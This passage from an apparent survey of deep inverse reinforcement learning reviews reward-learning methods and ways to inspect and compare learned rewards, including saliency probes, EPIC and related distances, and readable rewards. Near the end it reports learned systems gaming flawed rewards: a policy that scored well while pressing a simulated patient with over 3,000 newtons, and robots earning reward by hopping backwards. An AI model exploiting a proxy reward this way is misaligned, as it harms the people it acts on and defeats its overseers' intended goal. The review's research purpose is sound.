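Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used a language model to choose the relevant inputs. Their robot arm had to hand over a mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person, which they described with 19 numbers. Each demonstration came with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and GPT-4o marked which of the numbers mattered for it. During training, the algorithm added random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalised any change in the reward:

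loss = IRL loss + λ × (total change in reward when irrelevant inputs change)

Suppose the instruction concerns only the laptop, but the reward changes by 0.4 when the table's height changes. This adds 0.4λ to the loss, so training will remove the dependence unless the demonstrations strongly support it. Deleting the irrelevant inputs would be simpler, but a single mistake by the language model could remove an input that the reward should depend on. With a penalty, a mistake still biases the reward, but the demonstrations can partly correct the bias.

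If the instruction is just "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was probably avoiding. When several interpretations are plausible, the method trains on all of them. This provides more data but may include instructions the person did not mean.

Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance and up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that also used instructions. They did not make this comparison with deep IRL from demonstrations alone. All the simulated preferences were combinations of five features that are easy to name, such as distance from the laptop. A language model would probably help less with preferences that people find hard to put into words.

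Choosing the inputs also does not determine how they combine. Hwang and colleagues used 20 arrangements of the objects, which helps to show whether the cost depends on distance to the laptop or on the region where the laptop stood.

### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can also write the whole reward function. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, replaced the neural network with a short Python program and improved it by trial and error:

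1. A language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes several candidate programs.
2. The algorithm scores each program by how well it separates the expert's states from other states, using AIRL's classifier objective.
3. The language model revises the programs after seeing the states that they scored badly, and the algorithm keeps the best versions.
4. For the continuous tasks, a policy trains on the best program. The states it visits become new examples of non-expert behaviour, and the process repeats.

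In BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds, GRACE used eight demonstrations per task and did at least as well as GAIL with 2,000. On one task, its policy succeeded every time, while GAIL's succeeded 35% of the time. But GRACE's programs read a grid that listed the type and colour of every object, while GAIL's classifier had to recognise the objects in images. Part of the reduction in demonstrations therefore came from the inputs rather than the language model's prior knowledge.

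The continuous tasks allow a closer comparison. The next table gives average scores on four simulated robots.

| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE, two language models | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 and 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 and 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
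| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 and 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 and 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 200 helped GAIL greatly on Walker and Ant but only slightly on Hopper. GRACE did about as well as GAIL with 200 demonstrations on those three robots, but worse on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suggest that language models interpret poorly the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. These robots are also standard benchmarks with published reward functions, which may have been in the language models' training data. To reduce the chance of such overlap in BabyAI, the researchers included three new tasks.

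The programs perfectly separated expert states from other states on every BabyAI task. But on the task of opening a matching door, the resulting policy succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for a policy trained on the true reward. A reward can rank the recorded states correctly and still give a learner too little guidance on how to reach the good ones.

### Learning from a single demonstration

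Limiting the form of the cost can reduce the number of demonstrations needed to one. In *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020) reduced each camera image to four keypoints, positions that a network learns to track. The cost was a weighted sum of the squared distances between the keypoints and their goal positions, so the algorithm had to learn only the weights. It planned a movement with the current weights, measured how far the planned keypoints were from the demonstrated ones, and calculated how changing each weight would have changed the plan.

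In a test where a real robot arm moved an object sideways, costs learned from one demonstration worked about as well as costs learned from ten. This suggests that one was enough for such a simple task, but all ten demonstrations also moved the object along the same axis, so the other nine added little information.

Das and colleagues then used one video of a person placing a bottle on a shelf. They compared three kinds of learned weights with a default cost that weighted every keypoint equally. The table shows the mean squared distance from the goal at the end of the robot's movement.

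| Robot's starting position | Constant weights | Separate weights for each step | Weights that change smoothly over time | Default cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to where the person started | 40.99 | 6.12 | 4.26 | 26.96 |
| Closer to the shelf | 3.61 | 3.53 | 4.40 | 15.76 |

From the first position, the cost with constant weights did worse than the default. The person moved the bottle sideways and then down, and constant weights cannot emphasise one direction first and the other later. This cost had the fewest parameters, but it was too simple for the task, and more demonstrations of the same movement would not have changed that.

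Besides the demonstrations, the researchers recorded 108 short videos to train the keypoint detector and separate robot movements to learn the dynamics. For the bottle task, some of these movements came from controllers that could already roughly place the bottle. The experiment had no deep IRL baseline, so it does not show how many demonstrations the keypoints saved. The learned weights also depended on the planner's step size, so they might need rescaling for a different planner.

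Mehrdad and colleagues also learned from one demonstration, using a simulated seven-joint arm that reached for a target among four boxes. Their cost was a weighted sum of 37 features, mostly distances between parts of the arm and the boxes. After each change in the weights, the algorithm calculated the best movement for the new cost and kept the change only if the movement came closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost. The algorithm needed 14 of these calculated movements, while two rival methods used 20 and 55, all with the same demonstration.

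The features suited the task perfectly because Mehrdad and colleagues had created the demonstration by optimising a cost made from the same 37 features. Even so, the learned cost differed from the true one. Under the true weights, the movement it produced had a 14% higher cost than the best possible movement. After they moved the boxes and the target, its cost was twice that of the best movement. The learned cost was not necessarily worse, because in the new layout its movement avoided the boxes and the movement from the true cost hit them. If a feature had been missing, no choice of weights could have made up for it.

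### Starting from a prior

A prior is a more flexible kind of structure, because enough data can override it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) extends the Gaussian process method that had struggled on Binaryworld because it assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards. The paper adds another Gaussian process that first converts the inputs into new features, so states with very different inputs can end up close together if they have the same reward. To avoid overfitting, training penalises complicated conversions unless the demonstrations support them.

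With 128 demonstrations, the deep Gaussian process reconstructed the Binaryworld reward more accurately than the ordinary Gaussian process. Both did well on the training map, but the deep version was much better on a new map. It also did better on Objectworld and in a driving simulation. In the simulation, with 64 demonstrations, it avoided speeding near police cars more reliably than the other methods.

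The results show that learning which states are similar works better than assuming it. They do not show that a deep Gaussian process needs fewer demonstrations than a neural network, because Jin and colleagues did not compare the two, and the network in the original Binaryworld test had also learned an accurate reward from 128 demonstrations. All the tests used discrete states and known dynamics.

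An existing hand-made cost can also serve as a prior. IRL corrects the cost only in places that the drivers or the planner visit, so the network learns little about the rest of the map. A hand-made cost gives a value for every cell. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) first trained the network to copy that cost, then refined it with IRL, again using the 25,000 driving demonstrations from Milton Keynes.

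The pretrained network predicted people's routes better, with an average distance from the demonstrated path of 0.182, compared with 0.218 without pretraining and 0.286 for the hand-made cost. It also produced clearer boundaries around obstacles and misclassified fewer of them as drivable ground.

Refinement corrected some of the prior's mistakes. The hand-made cost classified ground as an obstacle if the heights within a cell varied too much, so it rejected slopes and underpasses but sometimes accepted stairs. After training on the demonstrations, the network accepted slopes and rejected stairs.

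However, refinement also introduced errors. The demonstrations were about 13 metres long, and beyond that distance all the learned costs showed obstacles that did not exist. The planner sometimes explored this area but the demonstrations never reached it, so IRL gave it a high cost, as if people had avoided it. Pretraining on a sensible cost did not prevent this. Wulfmeier and colleagues used the full dataset throughout, so their results show that pretraining improves the cost but not that it reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

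### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

All the methods so far restrict or guide the cost. Villin and colleagues instead let the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert gives each demonstration. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but the expert's time is scarce. For example, a laboratory can change an object's weight between demonstrations, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator.

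The method has two phases. In the warm-up phase, the learner cycles through all the available dynamics until it has a reasonable estimate of the reward. In the active phase, it estimates how much it could learn from each set of dynamics and requests a demonstration under the most informative one. The warm-up is necessary because this calculation depends on the expert's reward, which is unknown at the start.

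Dynamics are informative if the expert's behaviour under them depends strongly on something that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Suppose a cost has two weights, and the learner has 50 units of information about the first and 1 about the second. Another demonstration with the normal motor would add 1 unit about the first weight and nothing about the second, a relative gain of 1/50 = 0.02. A weaker motor would add 0.2 units about the first and 0.5 about the second. Its largest relative gain is 0.5/1 = 0.5, for the second weight, so the learner chooses the weaker motor. After ten demonstrations with that motor, the learner has 6 units about the second weight, and the relative gain from another one has fallen to 0.5/6, or about 0.08.

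Villin and colleagues measure transfer by training the best policy for the learned reward under each set of dynamics, then taking the worst-case shortfall from the best possible performance. They prove that after n rounds this shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Having more dynamics to choose from makes the warm-up longer but does not affect this rate.

The guarantee covers only the available dynamics. If a new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of those dynamics reveal, some error will remain however many demonstrations are collected. Reducing that error requires a better set of environments.

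The next table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. Each method learned from a set of ten small random environments. In one kind of set, the environments all differed from each other by similar amounts, while in the other, some were nearly alike and others very different.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
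| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied set, almost all the improvement came from using several environments, and actively choosing among them added little. Active choice helped much more in the unevenly varied set, where cycling through the environments used many demonstrations on ones that provided nearly the same information. With only one environment, IRL transferred slightly worse than behavioural cloning, even though both received the same number of demonstrations and IRL could train a new policy for each test.

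The largest reduction in demonstrations came from a test with 100 small mazes, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the performance that cycling achieved with 100. That result came from the version without a warm-up, which the theorem does not cover. The version with both phases caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are equally valuable.

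If the expert performs poorly because an environment is unfamiliar, the guarantee includes an additional error proportional to the shortfall. The theory and experiments also cover only finite sets of states and actions, and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to neural rewards by treating the outputs of the last hidden layer as the features. The calculation would then measure uncertainty only in the final weights, so it could miss errors in the features.

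## Inspecting and interpreting the recovered cost

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count interpretability as an advantage of IRL, while Sapora and colleagues call the neural rewards from deep IRL opaque and difficult to verify. Both can be right, since a cost explains behaviour only if someone can work out what it depends on. Deep IRL makes that hard in three ways.

### Three obstacles to reading a cost

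A neural cost is harder to interpret than a weighted sum of named features. Suppose the cost for a robot arm is such a sum, and one of the features is closeness to a laptop. Raising that feature's weight makes the arm keep further away, and setting it to zero makes the arm ignore the laptop. A network that takes in joint angles and object positions might compute the same cost, but its dependence on the laptop would be spread across thousands of weights, none of which means anything alone. Even in a network with a single layer of 32 hidden units, those units can be reordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways without changing the output.

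The cost may also contain a shaping term, which affects simple formulas as much as networks. For the point on a track, 1.1x² − 1.8xu + 0.1u² produced the same behaviour as x² + u². The first formula is easy to read, but a reader would wrongly conclude from it that the expert hardly minds effort.

Training fits the cost only in states that the expert or the learner visited. If neither ever turned a cup upside down, for example, the network still assigns that pose a cost, but the value comes from extrapolation and doesn't show how much the expert wants to avoid spilling.

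Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Replacing the network with a formula gives the cost named parts, but the formula can still contain shaping and be wrong far from the data.

### Probing a reward network

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (*Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, 2020) applied standard interpretability methods to neural rewards. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward would respond to a small change in each input. For large images, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the reward changed. They used the maps to guess how a network computed its reward, then tested these guesses on counterfactual inputs, which are artificial situations they built by hand.

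Michaud and colleagues trained the reward networks by regression on the true reward, not by IRL, using the states that an expert policy visited. This is easier than IRL because the network receives the true reward for every example. Rewards inferred from demonstrations alone probably have similar faults, but the study did not measure how often they occur.

In one test, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and the network received images of the grid before and after each move. Computing the true reward requires both images, because the agent hides the goal when standing on it. The saliency map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut of outputting 1 if no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, even though the agent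 had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they added a second goal and the agent reached one of the two.

The shortcut did surprisingly little harm on a grid with two goals. The network's outputs were very different from the true rewards, but a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because covering a goal still raised the output. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that erased all the goals, since the agent would head for that object.

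A similar shortcut appeared in the video game Seaquest, where the reward network depended mainly on the score display. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step after the reward, so the network couldn't use it and relied on the position of the ball instead. Consistent with the maps, hiding the score made the learned reward noisy in Seaquest but didn't change it in Breakout.

The maps were much less useful for predicting how well a policy would do, since the reward that looked fragile did not transfer worse than the one that looked sound. A policy trained on the learned Seaquest reward earned 41% as much as one trained on the true reward when the score was visible, and 58% when it was hidden. For Breakout, the figures were 39% and 35%.

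This is partly because a saliency map highlights any input that changes the output, even if the change doesn't affect the best behaviour. On the track, the true cost is flat when the point rests at its target. The version with the sine-shaped term has a slope of −4.5 with respect to the push there, so a saliency map would highlight the push even though this slope doesn't affect the best behaviour.

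Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and found many of the explanations subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps only for exploration. Michaud and colleagues' counterfactual inputs largely avoid these problems, because the test would have exposed a wrong guess about the missing goal, but the method still depends on someone thinking of the right input to try.

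### Comparing two costs without training a policy

In simulation, where the true cost is known, researchers usually judge a learned cost by training a policy on it and scoring that policy. This takes a lot of computation, and a poor score could be the fault of either the cost or the training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a direct comparison called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It adjusts each cost to remove shaping, then measures how well the adjusted costs correlate. For a cost c that depends on the state x, the action a and the next state x′, the adjusted cost is

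C(x, a, x′) = c(x, a, x′) + E[ γ c(x′, A, X′) − c(x, A, X′) − γ c(X, A, X′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. The average cost of leaving x includes any shaping attached to x, so subtracting that average cancels the shaping. Adding the discounted average for x′ cancels the shaping attached to the next state, and the last term removes any added constant. If ρ is the correlation between two adjusted costs over a chosen set of transitions, the distance between them is

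D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This runs from 0 for equivalent costs to 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a cost makes no difference.

Suppose the arm is either far from the vase or near it, and can move between the two in one step. Cost A is 1 for every step that ends near the vase and 0 otherwise. Cost B is twice cost A, plus a shaping term that adds 9 if the step ends near the vase and subtracts 10 if it starts there. Cost C is 1 when the arm moves from far to near and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, and all the distributions are uniform.

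| Step | A | B | C | A adjusted | B adjusted | C adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far to far | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.275 |
| Far to near | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Near to far | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.225 |
| Near to near | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.225 |

The distance between A and B is 0 because B's adjusted values are exactly twice A's, even though B looks nothing like A. C is 0.67 from A, although they differ in only one entry. That entry matters because under C, an arm already near the vase has no reason to leave.

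The result depends on which transitions go into the correlation. If we keep the adjusted values but use only the transitions that start far from the vase, A and C are perfectly correlated and their distance is 0.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate the same weakness. In a maze, it matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from a random policy and 0.00005 on data from an expert, because both policies rarely visited that spot. On data from a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage scored about −30, while one trained on the true reward scored −5. They therefore recommend data that covers a broad range of plausible transitions.

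### What EPIC found in learned rewards

The same maze was used to test rewards learned by several methods. The distances below come from the random policy's data, and the scores are measured under the true reward.

| Reward | Distance from true reward | Policy trained along with the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
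| Regression on true rewards | 0.04 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL was the only method here that learned from demonstrations. The policies it trained along with its rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable along the paths AIRL's own policies took, but not along the paths a new policy explores while still learning.

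Fu and colleagues had reported that, in their maze task, a state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one after the barrier moved. Gleave and colleagues used the same task. They describe AIRL's training as slow and unstable, so the quality of its reward may vary a lot between implementations.

EPIC also gives a loose upper bound on the total reward lost by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K measures how badly the chosen data covers the best policies' transitions. With γ = 0.99 and both K and ‖R‖ equal to 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 16. A reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 over the whole task, so even two nearly identical rewards could produce noticeably different policies.

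### Criticisms of EPIC and its successors

EPIC pairs states at random, so many of the transitions it uses are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural reward's output is arbitrary on such transitions because its training data contains nothing like them. In a simulated reaching task, a reward learned from comparisons had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward (0.165) than one learned by regression (0.182). But the policy trained on the first reward scored 33 and the policy trained on the second scored 82, so EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order.

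DARD, the measure proposed by Wulfe and colleagues, uses a model of the dynamics to pick next states that the robot could roughly reach. It gave distances of 0.064 and 0.050, which are in the right order, although the gap is small for such different policies. They warn that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring states have almost the same reward, as they do on robots with short time steps. It also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, but a change in dynamics is one of the main reasons for wanting a cost. EPIC covers transitions that might become possible later, but a learned cost has no reliable values for them.

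Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proved that a small EPIC distance does not limit the loss as a fraction of the range between the best and worst achievable performance. Their STARC measures do. They also guarantee the reverse, that a large distance means some pair of policies for which the wrong reward leads to a large loss. One version adjusts a reward by computing

E[ R(x, a, x′) − V(x) + γ V(x′) ]

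where V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for this version, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

The proofs cover only finite problems, and the one continuous experiment gave mixed results. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, but it should have been 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to accumulated noise in the estimate. The measure still ranked the rewards correctly, giving 1.26 for a reward that added a second target and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward.

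Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing value functions can take about as much work as training a policy, and these measures were supposed to avoid that work. They also show that real data covers little of the space. A grid of 10 by 10 squares has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Their measure, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's adjustment so that it works better when transitions are missing. When they used it to identify agents from rewards inferred by IRL, it rated rewards from the same agent as more similar, and rewards from different agents as less similar, than earlier measures did.

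*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, recommends distances of this kind for datasets that include the true rewards.

Someone who uses IRL on a real task has no true reward to compare the recovered cost with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing costs learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting the largest group of costs that agree. This helps only if the methods don't share a bias.

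### Costs built to be readable

Another approach is to learn a cost that is readable from the start. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) learned rewards that were short polynomials for four simulated robots. The candidate terms were the state variables and products of two or three of them. In the maximum entropy model, more probable trajectories have higher rewards, so the algorithm estimated how probable each expert trajectory was and kept the terms that best predicted that probability. They then fitted the weights with maximum entropy IRL.

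The recovered reward for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, had 12 terms, compared with 609 parameters for a small reward network. The largest weight, 1.59, was on forward speed, and the true reward also increases with forward speed. Doubling this weight raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. A reward network has no single weight that could be changed to make this adjustment.

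The whole formula is harder to read because forward speed also appears in products with other variables, including 0.57 × forward speed × the back thigh's rotation speed. Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average. If the thigh's rotation speed is three standard deviations below average and everything else is average, the effective weight on forward speed is 1.59 − 3 × 0.57 = −0.12, so going faster slightly lowers the reward. The expert probably had no such preference. Another term multiplies one variable by the square of another, with a weight of 1.03. If both are ten standard deviations above average, that term alone adds 1,030 to the reward. The formula is no more reliable than a network this far from the data, but a reader can at least see the problem.

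The next table gives the average score of policies trained on each reward.

| Robot | Expert | Polynomial | State variables only, no products | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,806 | 5,514 | 4,923 | 5,264 | 2,186 |
| Walker | 4,242 | 3,108 | 1,157 | 1,856 | 872 |
| Hopper | 2,901 | 2,110 | 1,222 | 1,289 | 628 |
| Ant | 1,970 | 2,236 | 1,681 | −1,189 | −389 |

With the polynomial reward, performance fell by 19% to 27% of the expert's score on three robots and did not fall on Ant. The simplest reward, which had no product terms, did nearly as well as the polynomial on HalfCheetah but much worse on Walker, so the performance lost by using a readable form depends on the task.

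The polynomial's lead over the neural methods is less convincing. GAIL reached only 22% of the expert's score on Hopper, whereas in Sapora and colleagues' experiments it reached 86% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward, with just ten demonstrations. The method of Baimukashev and colleagues produced a readable reward but still used 100 to 150 expert trajectories per robot. They did not test human demonstrations or real robots.

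Decision trees are another readable form. For the arm, a tree might first test whether the hand is within ten centimetres of the vase and, if not, whether the cup tilts by more than 20 degrees, with a fixed cost at the end of each branch. A reader can trace which test results led to a given cost. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents trees as a compromise between linear models, which can express too little, and neural networks, which are very hard to read. Its trees use one feature per rule, because rules that combine several features are far harder to interpret.

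Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, and used them to look for mismatches with what people wanted. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, found that an improved version was "broadly competitive" with neural networks on difficult tasks with many inputs. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) extends the idea to images. All these trees were learned from feedback on trajectories, which includes information about bad behaviour, so they may work less well with expert demonstrations alone.

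Researchers can also keep the network and explain it afterwards. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) does this because readable forms can lower performance. Others have fitted a decision tree to a trained reward network, but Michaud and colleagues object that the simpler model may leave out the faults an inspector is looking for.

Sapora and colleagues' GRACE, the most recent of these methods for continuous control, writes rewards as Python programs. Using these programs as rewards greatly reduced policy performance only on Walker. Finding each program took about 2,000 calls to a language model. On a set of grid-world tasks, the programs came to share clearly named functions, such as one for the agent's position.

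Even so, a GRACE program can contain more than the expert's goal. If a program separates expert states from other states but trains a poor policy, the language model rewrites it so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's path. This greatly improved learning on a task with two doors, but a reader could easily mistake the added guidance for something the expert cared about. Sapora and colleagues also acknowledge that code is poorly suited to inputs such as raw images, where neural networks do best.

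### Is a well-behaved policy enough?

Many users of IRL only want a policy. If a robot will keep doing the same task in conditions covered by its tests, an unreadable cost does no harm, and the robot's owner can discard the cost after training. GAIL in effect produces only a policy, since its classifier contains no usable cost once the learner matches the expert.

Testing a recovered reward by the behaviour it produces can miss errors that matter when conditions change. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both rankings put A first, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake until A becomes unavailable and the agent chooses C, the worst outcome for the user. They also compared two rewards on a small grid beside a cliff. The best route was the same under both when every move worked as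 intended, but if the agent could slip, one of the rewards made a longer, safer route worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, whereas a test of behaviour without slipping would have found no difference.

Good behaviour from the original policy is also weak evidence that the recovered cost can train a new policy. AIRL's rewards in the maze failed when used this way, and so did the pouring cost from guided cost learning.

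It can be hard to tell from video whether a policy behaves well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested rewards that language models had written as code, and two of its authors rated videos of the resulting policies. Their ratings of task completion had a correlation with the benchmark's score of 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, 0.36 for robots assisting patients, and 0.26 for humanoids. One policy scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from a video, but someone reading the reward could check whether it penalized that force.

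Michaud and colleagues give a more general argument for inspecting the reward. A passenger who doesn't know a city can't predict a driver's turns, but can understand that the driver is going to the airport. Similarly, as agents become more capable, their policies may become harder to follow while their goals stay about as simple. This argument applies to the expert's real goal, but not necessarily to a learned reward. For example, AIRL without its shaping term returns the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is as complicated as the policy itself.

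Readers can also miss flaws in a reward they can read. The humanoid benchmark's own walking and crawling rewards are ordinary code, but scripted robots earned at least 75% of the available reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Someone reading the code would have had to think of these behaviours to notice that it rewarded them.
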